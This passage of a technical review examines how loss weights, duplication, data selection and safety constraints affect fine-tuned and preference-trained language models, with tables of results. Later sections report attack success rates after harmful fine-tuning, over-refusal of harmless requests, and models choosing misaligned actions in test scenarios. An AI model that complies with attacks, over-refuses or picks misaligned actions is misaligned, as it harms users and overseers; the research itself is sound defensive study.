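Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weights more systematically. They weighted the loss on prompt tokens, which is usually ignored, separately from the loss on response tokens, trying weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 for each. With five models and three datasets, this made 525 fine-tuning runs.

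The usual weights, 0 for prompts and 1 for responses, never gave the best average score on the five benchmarks. The best weights improved on that score by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. The next table shows the results for each dataset.

| Dataset | Examples | Epochs | Average gain from the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-v2 | 150,000 | 1 | 6.2% |
| Alpaca-Cleaned | 52,000 | 2 | 10.1% |
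| LIMA | 1,000 | 5 | 3.3% |

The gain was smallest with the most epochs, but this is only weak evidence that the weights' effect fades. The three datasets also differ in size, quality and response length, and Chatterjee and colleagues did not vary the number of epochs within any of them.

The average gain is probably too high as well. For each model and dataset, the best of 35 settings was chosen using the same benchmark scores that were reported, so some of the improvement is luck. For Mistral-7B on Tülu-v2, the best setting gave prompts zero weight, so it differed from the usual loss only by a constant factor on every response token. An optimizer like Adam largely cancels such a factor, yet the score was 1.6% higher, which hints at how much luck can add. Several other combinations of model and dataset gained 10% to 20%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

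Many of the runs also did more than rebalance examples, because raising the prompt weight from zero gives the model new text to learn. The vanishing effect concerns only positive weights, since adding or removing data can change the max-margin solution, although *Data Optimization for LLMs* counts data selection as a hard version of reweighting. In this experiment, the best prompt weight was above zero in more than half of the combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

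Part of the benefit survived further training. Chatterjee and colleagues trained all 525 models with DPO for two more epochs on about 60,000 preference pairs. The models whose weights had worked best before this stage still scored 2.44% higher than the conventionally tuned ones, down from 6.55%. Some of that drop would be expected even if the weights' effect hadn't faded, because settings that come out best partly by luck tend to do less well when measured again.

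### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary both the loss weights and the number of epochs in a model that generates text. Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weights but fixed the number of epochs for each dataset, and Kopiczko and colleagues varied the number of epochs but not the weights.

Combining the two designs would test this directly. A researcher could fine-tune a model on a fixed set of refusals and ordinary answers, with weights of 1, 4 and 16 on the refusals, for between 1 and 128 epochs. Each run would need its own learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not gone through the final decay. Several random seeds per setting would show how much the models differ by chance.

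The most informative measurement would be the probability of refusing on held-out prompts, taken at the first token where refusals and ordinary answers diverge. If the effect of the weights fades as it does in classifiers, the top choices of models trained with different weights should become as similar as those of models trained with different seeds. The odds of refusing could still differ, as in the two-message example, so the researcher would need to record probabilities as well as top choices.

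The test would also have to distinguish fading from overfitting, which can start much earlier, as it did in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. If refusals on new prompts became less reliable with more epochs, comparing the weighted model with an unweighted one trained for the same number of epochs would help identify the cause. The weighted model's answers would move closer to the unweighted model's if the effect of the weights were fading, but would stay different if the extra weight had caused overfitting.

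## Does the effect appear in preference training?

Preference training meets the conditions for the vanishing effect more easily than most training does. Most comparisons have a single label, which a large model can fit, and the standard loss keeps falling as the model assigns that label a higher probability. But developers usually stop after one to three epochs, which is probably too early for the weights to lose most of their influence. When raters disagree about the same two responses, weighting one side's labels differently continues to affect the model however long training lasts.

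### The loss that reward models and DPO share

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one of which a rater labeled better. Developers use these pairs in two main ways. They can train a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to response y for prompt x, and then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write high-scoring responses. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

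Both usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the difference between their scores. The loss on a pair is then

log(1 + exp(−m)),

where m is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. This is the same loss as for the two-class classifiers in the first section, with the score difference as the margin. The two methods differ only in what counts as a score:

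- Reward model: m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)
- DPO: m = β · h, where h = log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the starting model. The gap h is how much training has changed the log-odds between the two responses, and β sets how strongly DPO should keep the model near its starting point. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 means training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

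### Why preference pairs are usually separable

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts, each with one pair of responses and one label. No label contradicts another, so a large enough model can give every pair a positive margin, including pairs that another rater would have labeled the other way. The data are therefore separable, and the loss keeps falling toward zero as the margins grow.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, measured how large the differences can become. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize articles, using DPO with β = 0.1. By the end of training, the average gap h was about 73. Multiplying by β gives a margin of about 7.3, and the loss on a pair with that margin is about 0.0007.

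Contradictory preferences prevent this. The simplest case is a pair that raters label differently. Another is a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The three margins in a cycle always add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the model gives each preference a probability of 50%. A weight of 4 on "A beats B" raises its probability to 83% and lowers the other two to 31%, and further training does not reverse the change.

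### The weakening pull toward the starting model

DPO's pull toward the starting model may not stop the margins from growing. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this pull weakens as preferences become more one-sided and fails completely when they are unanimous.

Take two responses, A and B, that the starting model considers equally likely, and let p be the share of raters who prefer A. To match the raters, the score difference must be log(p/(1 − p)). The best model under DPO then has log-odds of

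log(p/(1 − p)) / β

in favor of A. If every rater prefers A, the score difference is infinite, and dividing it by β makes no difference. The model should never produce B, however large β is.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logarithm with the preference probability itself. In the same example, the log-odds of IPO's best model are (p − ½)/β, which is at most 1/(2β). The table shows how often each method's best model would choose A.

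| Raters who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 60% | 52% |
| 99% | 99% | 71% | 62% | 52% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 86% | 62% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 52% |

Preferences are seldom unanimous, but they often look unanimous in a small sample. A pair with only one label always does. Even with three raters per pair, each with an 80% chance of preferring A, all three agree 52% of the time.

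Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in a toy problem with three responses, where A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 steps with Adam, DPO converged to always choosing A at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the starting model when β was large.

They also suggest why a separate reward model may be safer. In practice, reward models underfit one-sided preferences, so their scores stay finite, and regularization toward the starting model stays effective in the reinforcement learning that follows. Example weights would also still have an effect in a reward model that underfits.

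### Weights in DPO and IPO

For a single pair, the IPO loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, the squared loss has a target of 5 for the gap h. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the squared loss stops raising the gap at this target and lowers it if it overshoots, whereas the logistic loss keeps raising the gap with an ever smaller gradient.

In DPO, giving a pair a weight of 10 shifts a large margin by log 10, or 2.3, as in the separable classifier. That is nearly a third of the final margin of 7.3 in Agarwal and colleagues' run. The margin would have to reach 23, where the loss is about 10⁻¹⁰, for the shift to be only a tenth of it.

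In IPO, a pair's weight changes how fast the model reaches the target, but not the target itself. The next table shows two pairs, one with weight 1 and one with weight 10, under gradient descent with very small steps. It assumes that training on one pair does not affect the other. Times are not comparable between the two losses.

| Training time | DPO margin, weight 1 | DPO margin, weight 10 | IPO gap, weight 1 | IPO gap, weight 10 |
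|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.18 | 3.16 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 9.21 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Under DPO, the heavier pair keeps a lead of about 2.3 that slowly becomes less important, whereas under IPO the lead quickly disappears. IPO's finite target therefore keeps the model near its starting point but does not preserve the influence of the weights.

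Pairs in a real dataset do affect one another, but the squared-loss theorem in the first section suggests the same outcome for an overparameterized linear model that meets every target. An exact formula for weighted IPO shows when the weights drop out. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, derived it for a model whose scores are linear in its parameters θ:

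θ = (1/(2β)) · (SᵀWS)⁻¹ · SᵀW · **1**.

Each row of S is the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair, W is a diagonal matrix of weights, and **1** is a column of ones. With more pairs than parameters, the model generally cannot meet every target, so W affects the solution. With as many pairs as parameters and an invertible S, W cancels out and the formula reduces to S⁻¹**1**/(2β). With more parameters than pairs, the inverse in the formula does not exist, but the squared-loss theorem covers that case.

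The vanishing of weights in IPO is inferred from linear theory and may not hold for a transformer, because its log-probabilities are not linear in its parameters and it might not fit its targets. Agarwal and colleagues also trained their summarizer with a squared loss whose target, at their reported setting of β = 0.5, would be a gap of 2. The average gap at the end of training was about 4.7, so the model apparently had not fit its targets.

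### When raters disagree

If ten raters compare the same two responses and seven prefer A, DPO's loss without weights is lowest when the model predicts a 70% chance that A wins. That prediction corresponds to a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a larger margin would increase the loss.

Giving the three labels for B a weight of w changes their share of the total from 30% to 0.3w/(0.3w + 0.7). This shifts the best margin, and the shift persists. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the general target for the logistic loss is the log-odds of the raters' preference, and for the squared loss it is a value proportional to the difference between the two sides' shares. The table shows these targets for the example, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that assigns A and B equal probability.

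| Weight on labels for B | Share for B after weighting | Odds in the best DPO model | Odds in the best IPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 4,800 to 1 for A | 7 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 46% | 5 to 1 for A | 1.5 to 1 for A |
| 4 | 63% | 220 to 1 for B | 4 to 1 for B |
| 10 | 81% | 2 million to 1 for B | 22 to 1 for B |

In DPO, the small β makes the model's preference much stronger than the raters'. A modest weight can therefore reverse the model's behavior if it raises the minority's share of the total weight above half, which here requires a weight above 7/3.

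These weights apply only to the labels on one side of the disagreement. Weighting all ten labels equally acts like weighting a whole context in pretraining. The best margin stays at 0.85 as long as the model can fit every pair at once.

A developer can also make the loss account for disagreement over labels. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses the worst-case loss when up to a share ρ of the labels might have gone the other way, which adds a penalty of ρ times any positive margin. The margin that minimizes this loss is infinite if ρ = 0 and log((1 − ρ)/ρ) if ρ is between 0 and ½, which is 4.6 for ρ = 0.01 and 0.85 for ρ = 0.3. Weighting a pair still doesn't change this margin, because the weight multiplies the penalty and the original loss equally.

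Many datasets have only one label per pair, so most disagreement is between the labels of similar pairs. One rater might prefer a cautious answer to a medical question while another prefers a direct answer to a slightly different question. As with similar contexts in pretraining, the weights lose their influence if the model eventually memorizes both labels. They also lose it if the prompt identifies the rater's group, because the model can then learn a separate preference for each group.

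### Experiments that weight groups of raters

Ramesh and colleagues wanted to stop a majority's preferences from overriding those of smaller groups. Their method multiplies each group's loss by a weight that rises during training if the group's accumulated loss is high. They compared it with ordinary training and, in synthetic tests, with fixed weights inversely proportional to group size.

The synthetic data had 300 preference pairs from two groups, and the model had only four parameters. In tests with groups of unequal size, one group was four times as large as the other.

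| Difference between the groups | Fixed weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | Close to adaptive weights | Lowest worst-group loss, by a small margin |
| Responses only | Identical to no weights | Lower worst-group loss |
| Size and responses | Much higher worst-group loss than adaptive weights | Lowest worst-group loss |

These results are averages over 20 runs. For IPO, Ramesh and colleagues computed each parameter update with an exact formula, so the weights' influence could not have been a temporary effect of early stopping. The influence lasted because four parameters generally cannot fit all 300 targets. In some variants, however, adaptive IPO overfitted and chose worse responses than ordinary IPO, even though its worst-group loss was lower.

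Their test on a language model is closer to practice. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Each preference pair compared a country's most popular answer with a randomly chosen alternative. Averaged over five seeds, adaptive IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO on the worst-performing country.

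This seems to contradict the linear theory. The prompt named the country, so different countries' labels did not conflict, and a 2-billion-parameter model has ample capacity to fit about 2,000 training pairs. Ramesh and colleagues also trained for fairly long, continuing until convergence and cutting the learning rate after 4,000 steps without improvement. Even at one pair per step, 4,000 steps is about two epochs.

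But the model may not have met its targets. With β = 0.01, the target gap was 50, so meeting it would require multiplying the odds between two single-letter answers by e⁵⁰. The methods differed in their learning rates as well as their weights. The adaptive runs used twice the learning rate and cut it when the worst group's validation loss stopped improving, whereas the ordinary runs did so based on the average loss. The adaptive weights were not compared with fixed weights on this task.

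In a newer test by Jian and Yang, group weights made almost no difference. They built preference pairs from a dataset of emotional text, sorted the pairs into six clusters and changed the clusters' proportions between training and testing. One version of their method uses only adaptive group weights and includes Ramesh and colleagues' approach as a special case. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

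| Model and method | Same proportions in testing | Changed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | 77.78% | 76.15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, group weights | 77.27% | 76.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 86.19% | 83.44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, group weights | 87.02% | 83.39% |

The largest change was 0.8 points, and two of the four changes were negative. A different version, which trains on slightly perturbed prompts and uses no group weights, raised Qwen's accuracy under changed proportions to 80.43%. These results fit the theory that weights on whole groups matter little once a model can fit every group. They are only weak evidence that the effect fades, though, because Jian and Yang limited how far the weights could move from the original proportions and did not track the weights' effect over training. The clusters also came from the text and did not represent people with conflicting preferences.

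Neither study varied both fixed weights and the number of epochs.

### How long preference training lasts

Developers often train reward models for only one epoch and run DPO for one to three. Jian and Yang trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters for one epoch in their tests of general ability. Chatterjee and colleagues used two epochs of DPO in the experiment described in the previous section.

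During a single epoch, each batch is new to the model, so the model does no better on it than on held-out pairs, some of which it still ranks incorrectly. In Jian and Yang's emotion experiments, models trained with ordinary DPO ranked 87% and 89% of test pairs correctly, even when the test set had the same group proportions as the training set. If a model gives the preferred response an 88% chance of winning, the margin is only 2.0, which is less than the shift of 2.3 that a weight of 10 produces. Weights should therefore have a strong effect in a one-epoch run.

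Over two or three epochs, the model starts to fit individual labels, and the margins on training pairs grow faster than those on new pairs. The weights lose some of their influence, but other problems may appear first. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, an automated judge's preference for the DPO model's summaries peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. A developer who stopped at the peak would have done so before the average gap reached 73. With the squared loss, quality rose about as quickly and then held steady, so a developer could train for longer, giving the weights more time to lose their effect.

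### Training on freshly sampled responses

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses throughout training, and a reward model scores them. PPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, repeatedly samples from the current model and updates it on the results (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*). The original vanishing effect does not apply directly because there is no fixed set of responses to interpolate.

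The objective also has a finite solution. Developers typically subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under the best model, the probability of each response is then its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the scores are finite, every response that the starting model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that this penalty is active throughout training, whereas DPO's constraint holds only at its optimal solution.

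Jiang and colleagues observe that DPO and IPO control only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. In Agarwal and colleagues' DPO run, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell sharply, and those of the rejected summaries fell faster. If a developer upweights pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer, the weight widens the gap between them but doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse more often, because the model could move toward a third kind of response that is not in the data.

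Weights on prompts can still lose their effect in reinforcement learning, for the same reason as weights on contexts in pretraining. Ramesh and colleagues proved that, for a given reward function and an unrestricted model, optimizing for the worst-off group has the same solution as ordinary training. Ordinary training already gives each prompt its best response distribution, which is also the best for the prompt's group, so changing the groups' weights cannot improve it.

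Weights used earlier, to train the reward model, affect the final behavior more directly. When raters disagree, a weight of w on one side changes the difference between the two responses' scores by log w, which changes the optimal model's odds between those responses by a factor of w^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a weight of 2 changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. Later reinforcement learning doesn't undo this, because it treats the scores as fixed.

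Fresh sampling can miss rare behavior. If a model refuses a certain request once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight responses includes a refusal only 0.8% of the time. Reweighting can't reinforce a refusal in the other batches because they don't contain one. A preference dataset can include the refusal every time. But Raheja and Pochhi note that methods limited to a fixed dataset get no signal about good responses missing from it. They describe a compromise in which the model generates new responses, raters compare them, and DPO trains on the new pairs before the cycle repeats. Replacing the pairs each round also leaves less time to fit any one set.

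Some on-policy methods for minority preferences don't use sample weights. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead compares each response's reward with the rewards of its own preference group, so a response that is good by a minority's standards gets a positive training signal even if the majority's rewards are generally higher.

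## Which ways of emphasizing rare examples are likely to last?

New, varied examples are the most likely to have a lasting effect, because they can change which decision boundary fits the data. Loss weights and repeated copies leave that boundary where it was, so their influence should fade as a model fits its training set. A constraint on the safety loss keeps working as long as some of the training data conflicts with it. No experiment appears to have compared all these methods on one language model, so this comparison rests partly on theory.

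### One dataset, five methods

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 20,000 ordinary examples and 200 refusals of harmful requests. To give the refusals more emphasis, the developer could:

- give each refusal a loss weight of 10
- show the model each refusal ten times per epoch
- collect more refusals, for a total of 2,000 distinct ones
- remove 18,000 of the ordinary examples
- require the loss on the 200 refusals to stay below a limit

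Every method except the loss limit raises the refusals' share of the total weight from 1% to about 9%, but the training runs differ considerably. With batches of 128, weighting the loss leaves about 28% of batches without any refusals, while copying refusals or adding new ones puts about 12 in each batch. Removing ordinary data shortens an epoch from 158 updates to 17.

The next table gives predictions, not results. They assume that the model can distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones, trains with cross-entropy loss, and memorizes refusals as quickly as Kopiczko and colleagues' models memorized reasoning traces. Each entry describes the difference from training for the same number of epochs without emphasis.

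| Method | Prediction for 1 epoch | Prediction for 3 epochs | Prediction for 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 10 | More refusals | Most of the effect remains | Nearly the same top choices; sampling odds may still differ |
| Ten copies | More refusals, already largely memorized | More refusals, almost fully memorized; overfitting likely | Nearly the same top choices, apart from overfitting |
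| 2,000 distinct refusals | More refusals, little memorization | More refusals, including on new kinds of request | The boundary stays in its new place |
| 18,000 ordinary examples removed | Little effect after only 17 updates | More refusals, weaker ordinary skills | Lasting effect if the removed examples were near the boundary |
| Limit on the safety loss | More refusals until the model meets the limit | Smaller effect as the model meets the limit | Little effect, since ordinary training also meets the limit |

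The predictions for the loss weight follow from the two-message example, where a weight of 10 shifts the boundary by 0.27 at a weighted loss of 0.1 and by 0.13 at a loss of 0.001. Training for one to three epochs would probably leave the loss above 0.1 on many of the tokens that matter, while 30 epochs would bring it close to zero.

Upweighting or duplicating the rare examples would keep its effect for longer if some ordinary examples contained compliant responses to requests that the model cannot yet distinguish from the harmful ones.

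### How new examples move the boundary

In the two-message example, the harmful message is at x = 1 and the harmless one is at x = −1. After very long training, the boundary lies midway between the closest harmful and harmless messages. The table shows how changes to the data affect the boundary's final position.

| Change | Final boundary |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Weight of 10 on the harmful message, or ten copies of it | 0 |
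| New harmful message at x = 2 | 0 |
| New harmful message at x = 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Harmless message at x = −1 replaced by one at x = −2 | −0.5 |

A new example therefore has a lasting effect only if it lies closer to the boundary than the existing ones. The message at x = 2 makes no difference because the model already classifies it easily. Similarly, adding 1,800 refusals of requests almost identical to the original 200 might do little more than adding 1,800 copies of the originals. Requests whose purpose is disguised, or that involve a kind of harm missing from the original set, are more likely to move the boundary.

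Harmless examples near the boundary matter too, because they keep the boundary from moving too far. Removing them makes the model more likely to refuse reasonable requests, and more training on the remaining data won't fix this.

In a large neural network, the relevant distances are between learned representations, which change during training. A developer cannot determine these distances from the text, but the model's current mistakes partly indicate where new examples would help.

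### How many safety examples to add

In an experiment that closely resembles the running case, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three epochs on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 50 to 1,000 safety examples. They varied the number and selection of the safety examples but not their loss weights.

Their best-performing selection method overall used only refusals of harmful requests and drew equally from each category of harm. The table compares it with random selection. An automated scorer rated the harmfulness of responses to 700 prompts on a scale from 0 to 4. The attack success rate is the share of prompts in a separate adversarial set that got an unsafe answer.

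| Safety examples | Harm score, random | Harm score, balanced refusals | Attack success, random | Attack success, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 51% | 47% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27% | 20% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14% | 12% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7% | 6% |

Selection helped most with about 150 examples, where it lowered the harm score by 0.29. Adding another 100 random examples lowered it by 0.53, so in this range adding examples helped more than choosing them carefully. Beyond 500 examples, neither made much difference.

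Larger safety sets also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Pham and colleagues measured this with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. Increasing the number of refusals in the running case from 200 to 2,000 could therefore cause lasting over-refusal. It would probably be better to add a few hundred varied refusals along with harmless requests that resemble the refused ones, although Pham and colleagues did not test that combination.

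### Why a few examples can be enough

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of examples matters when safety data make up about 1% of the total, as in the running case. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch on each of seven tasks. Their method changes only which examples the developer selects. It generates the model's answer to each harmful prompt, measures how far that answer is from a reference refusal in the model's internal representations, and selects the prompts with the largest distances.

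The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the seven tasks, for two sources of safety data. The rows for balanced refusals use Pham and colleagues' selection method.

| Safety data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
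| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

The paper highlights the drop from 59.2% to 13.7% in Llama, but the 59.2% came from adding random BeaverTails examples, which made the model much less safe than adding no safety data. The improvement over adding none was 6.5 points. The data source often mattered more than the selection method. For Llama and Mistral, random examples from Aegis worked better than the best selection from BeaverTails.

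Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler test that gives clearer evidence about which prompts to choose. They divided harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered, then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three cases, training on the prompts the model had answered produced safer models than training on those it had refused. Since the responses were identical, the difference must have come from the prompts.

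This result fits the theory. Increasing a prompt's weight or adding copies of it has little effect once the model already refuses it. A prompt that the model wrongly answers produces a large gradient at first, and it may also lie where the boundary needs to move. But each model trained for only one epoch, so the experiment shows that a few examples can have a large effect without showing that the effect survives long training. In tests with different amounts of safety data, models that became safer generally also refused more harmless requests.

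### Removing examples

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) compares removal with loss weights in the same experiment. The training set had 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The method scores each example by its similarity to 50 trusted examples and its distance from a set of harmful ones. It can use the scores to weight the loss, to drop the lowest-scoring 20% of examples, or both. After two epochs, Llama 3.1 8B had these harmfulness scores:

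| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| All examples kept | 0.426 | 0.377 |
| Lowest 20% removed | 0.205 | 0.197 |

Removing examples helped far more than weighting them, but the weighting was probably very mild. The paper's formula makes each weight proportional to exp(sᵢ), where the scores sᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so no weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another. With the total score spread over thousands of examples, most weights would be almost equal.

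The removed examples also included many harmful ones, which directly contradict the model's earlier safety training. The developer in the running case would remove harmless examples, so the benefit could be much smaller. Research on image classifiers provides better evidence about removing harmless examples. Wang and colleagues, who traced the vanishing effect to the tail of the loss function, found that discarding images from overrepresented groups was a strong baseline even in networks that fitted all the remaining images.

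Keeping only 2,000 of the 20,000 ordinary examples would give the model much less data to learn from on every other task.

### Constraining the safety loss

A limit on the safety loss works like a self-adjusting loss weight. The method adds enough of the safety gradient to keep training from pushing the loss above the limit, and adds nothing when the loss is comfortably below it.

A limit on the average loss can still allow serious failures on a few examples. Suppose further fine-tuning leaves the loss on 190 refusals unchanged but raises it by 2 nats on each of the other 10. The average rises by only 0.1 nats, but the model becomes about seven times less likely to produce each of those 10 refusals. More generally, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that an average limit of μ allows a share α of examples to get worse by more than τ whenever ατ is less than μ.

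They instead limit how many examples get worse. In their main experiments, the loss could rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of safety examples. A count changes in jumps, which gradient descent cannot follow, so they use a stricter condition that changes smoothly:

average of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) ≤ 0.05,

where Δ is the increase in an example's loss. This simplifies to

average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

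The condition still uses an average, but improvements on some examples can no longer offset declines on others. The limit is also tight enough to guarantee the 5% target on the examples it covers. In the case with 10 damaged refusals, the average increase of 0.1 would be 20 times the limit.

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three models on 5,000 safe responses. They then fine-tuned the models for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, and used the same 5,000 safe responses for the constraint. The method changes neither the number of task examples nor their weights. The table shows the results when the harmless half was grade-school mathematics.

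| Model | Harmful answers before task training | After, no constraint | After, with constraint | Math accuracy, no constraint | Math accuracy, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint preserved the models' existing safety for 20 epochs, despite a large amount of harmful data. But it did not make them safer, so Llama still gave harmful answers to 79% of the test prompts. It also roughly doubled the time per training step and reduced math accuracy in two of the three models.

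In the running case, the ordinary examples are harmless and may not conflict much with the refusals, so the constraint could be inactive for most of a long training run. With 200 refusals instead of 5,000, the constraint would also cover far fewer kinds of request.

### Protecting the tokens that start a refusal

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply a penalty to particular tokens. They identified 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "Such", that a safety-trained model uses more readily than its pretrained version when responding to harmful prompts. In the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 7B, raising the scores of these tokens cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect.

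PACT is a fine-tuning method that penalizes a model if its probabilities for these tokens drift from those of the original safety-trained model. The tokens with the largest differences get the largest weights. These weights apply to parts of the penalty, not to training examples, and PACT doesn't change which examples are used or how many.

The researchers added the components one at a time while fine-tuning the safety-trained Qwen2.5 7B for three epochs on news classification. They used 5,000 examples, 10% of which were harmful.

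| Training method | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0% |
| Penalty on all tokens | 73.0% |
| Penalty on safety tokens only | 69.0% |
| Larger weights on the most important safety tokens | 51.5% |
| Reference probabilities adjusted for harmful prompts | 10.5% |
| Adjustment reduced later in the response | 13.5% |

The weights helped, but correcting the reference probabilities helped more. Partway through a harmful answer, even a safety-trained model becomes less likely to refuse, so its probabilities are a poor target. PACT partly replaces them with the same model's probabilities without the user's prompt. Classification accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 89.9% in all these runs.

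The weights in this penalty should keep their effect longer than weights on examples the model has already fitted, because the penalty has a finite target and the harmful training examples keep pulling the model away from it. The protection still weakened somewhat. The scores of the safety tokens gradually declined over five epochs, though much less than without the penalty.

### Keeping loss weights effective

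A developer who prefers loss weights can preserve their influence in three ways.

Early stopping ends training while the loss weights still have a large effect. But the model may not have finished learning the ordinary tasks by then, and the developer needs separate examples of the rare behavior to decide when to stop. Setting aside 50 of the 200 refusals for this would leave 150 for training.

Strong regularization works only if it stops the model from fitting its training data, so when it works, it lowers accuracy on those data and possibly on ordinary tasks.

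The remaining option is to change the loss function. In their 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m for a large margin m. With this tail, a weight w gives

w/m = 1/(m/w).

The weight w now divides the margin instead of subtracting a fixed log w from it, so the weight's relative influence does not shrink as the margins grow.

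Their general result gives a simple answer for the two-message example. After very long training, the harmful message's margin is w^(1/3) times that of the harmless one, and the boundary settles at

x = −(w^(1/3) − 1)/(w^(1/3) + 1).

A weight of 10 permanently moves the boundary to −0.37, and a weight of 1,000 moves it to −0.82. The cube root also helps explain why the weights may need to be large. In a linear model of imbalanced classes, Wang and colleagues proved that weighting the rare class by about the cube of the imbalance gives a small test error when the classes are far enough apart. Under severe imbalance, the max-margin classifier in the same model has an error of at least 12.5%.

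The researchers also trained image classifiers beyond perfect training accuracy, using photographs of cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance and a small sample of celebrity photographs. With weights, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9 points over cross-entropy. The gains required tuning, and the researchers could raise the weights only until training became unstable.

The drawback could be greater in a language model, because a loss with a heavier tail would generally change the probabilities from which the model samples text. A developer might use such a loss only for a classifier that controls whether the model refuses, and use cross-entropy for text generation.

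Wang and colleagues point out that multiplying a rare class's score during training can have a lasting effect, but the effect of adding a constant to the score fades, as the effect of a loss weight does.

### Emphasis before fine-tuning

Developers can also emphasize a behavior during pretraining or just before fine-tuning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the effect lasts. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In some runs, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

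They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The pretrained model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without synthetic documents and 9% of the time with documents about well-behaved AI. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents.

Every model then received the same fine-tuning, with two epochs on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Under a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, versus 34% for the ordinary model. The documents' effect therefore lasted through about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

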